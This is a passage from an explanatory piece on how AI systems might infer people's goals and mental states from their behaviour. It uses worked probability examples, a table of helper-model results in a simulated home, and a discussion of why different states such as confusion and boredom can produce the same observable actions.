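The first sum is higher when the probability is on goals that explain the actions, and the second is higher when it is spread over several goals. Suppose a person picks up a plate, an action with a likelihood of 0.6 if they are setting the table and 0.2 if they are loading the dishwasher. If the two goals were equally plausible beforehand, Bayes' rule gives 75% for the table and 25% for the dishwasher. The reward is −0.92 for those probabilities, −1.06 for 50% each and −1.20 for complete certainty about the table.

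Like a proper score, this reward is highest for the correct probabilities, but it needs no label. "Correct" here means correct according to *L* and *π*, so if the planner is wrong about how people behave, the training rewards the wrong probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues tested the result in a simulated home, where a helper guesses a person's goal and fetches things for them. The table shows how much faster the person finished with the helper than alone.

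| Model guessing the goal | Simulated people | 12 real participants |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with MindZero | 19.1% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.7% | 23.4% |

With the real participants, the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. The gain with simulated people depended heavily on the probabilities. It fell from 19.1% to 10.3% when the model could propose only one goal, and to 5.2% without the term that rewards spreading probability. Removing the plausibility term reduced the gain only to 17.0%, but that term stopped the model from earning high rewards by proposing goals that included every object in the house.

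This is good evidence that a model can learn from behaviour to infer goals. But goals in a kitchen are an easy case. The researchers knew each person's task, so they could check the answers, and someone setting a table has to pick up plates, whereas a distressed user doesn't have to do anything in particular.

### When different states lead to the same behaviour

Confused users and bored users may both leave. *Mind Modeling* (Gena, 2026) gives a similar example, in which an assistive robot notices that an elderly person hesitates and doesn't mention their medication. The person may believe they have already taken it, may have forgotten, or may be avoiding the subject.

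Suppose 60% of confused users, 60% of bored users and 10% of contented users leave within ten minutes. For a particular user, system A assigns a 70% probability to confusion, 20% to boredom and 10% to contentment, and system B swaps the first two figures. Both forecast a 55% chance that the user leaves within ten minutes, so they get the same Brier score for predicting departures, however large the sample of such users.

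The natural reply is to forecast more than one behaviour. Suppose 40% of confused users and 10% of other users rephrase their question, while 80% of confused users and 20% of other users accept an offer of a simpler explanation.

| Forecast | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves within ten minutes | 55% | 55% |
| Rephrases the question | 31% | 16% |
| Accepts a simpler explanation | 62% | 32% |

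If about 60% of these users accept the explanation, that counts against system B's diagnosis. But the diagnosis can still be made to fit by assuming that bored users accept explanations more often than expected, and a similar adjustment can be made for every other behaviour. To prevent this, researchers have to measure independently how confused people behave, for instance by giving volunteers a deliberately muddled explanation and watching what they do. Volunteers may not behave like customers, but such an experiment would at least establish some of the numbers before the systems make their forecasts.

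Someone who shares Dennett's view of belief could say that a claim about a mental state only has to predict behaviour successfully. On that view, the predictions have to cover everything the user does and would do, which is a far stronger condition than a good Brier score on three behaviours in a chat window.

The user's state doesn't matter for some purposes. A company that only wants to know how many users will leave can forecast that directly, without estimating how many are bored. But if it wants to help a user, it has to know whether the user is confused or bored, because a simpler explanation may keep a confused user in the chat and drive a bored one away.
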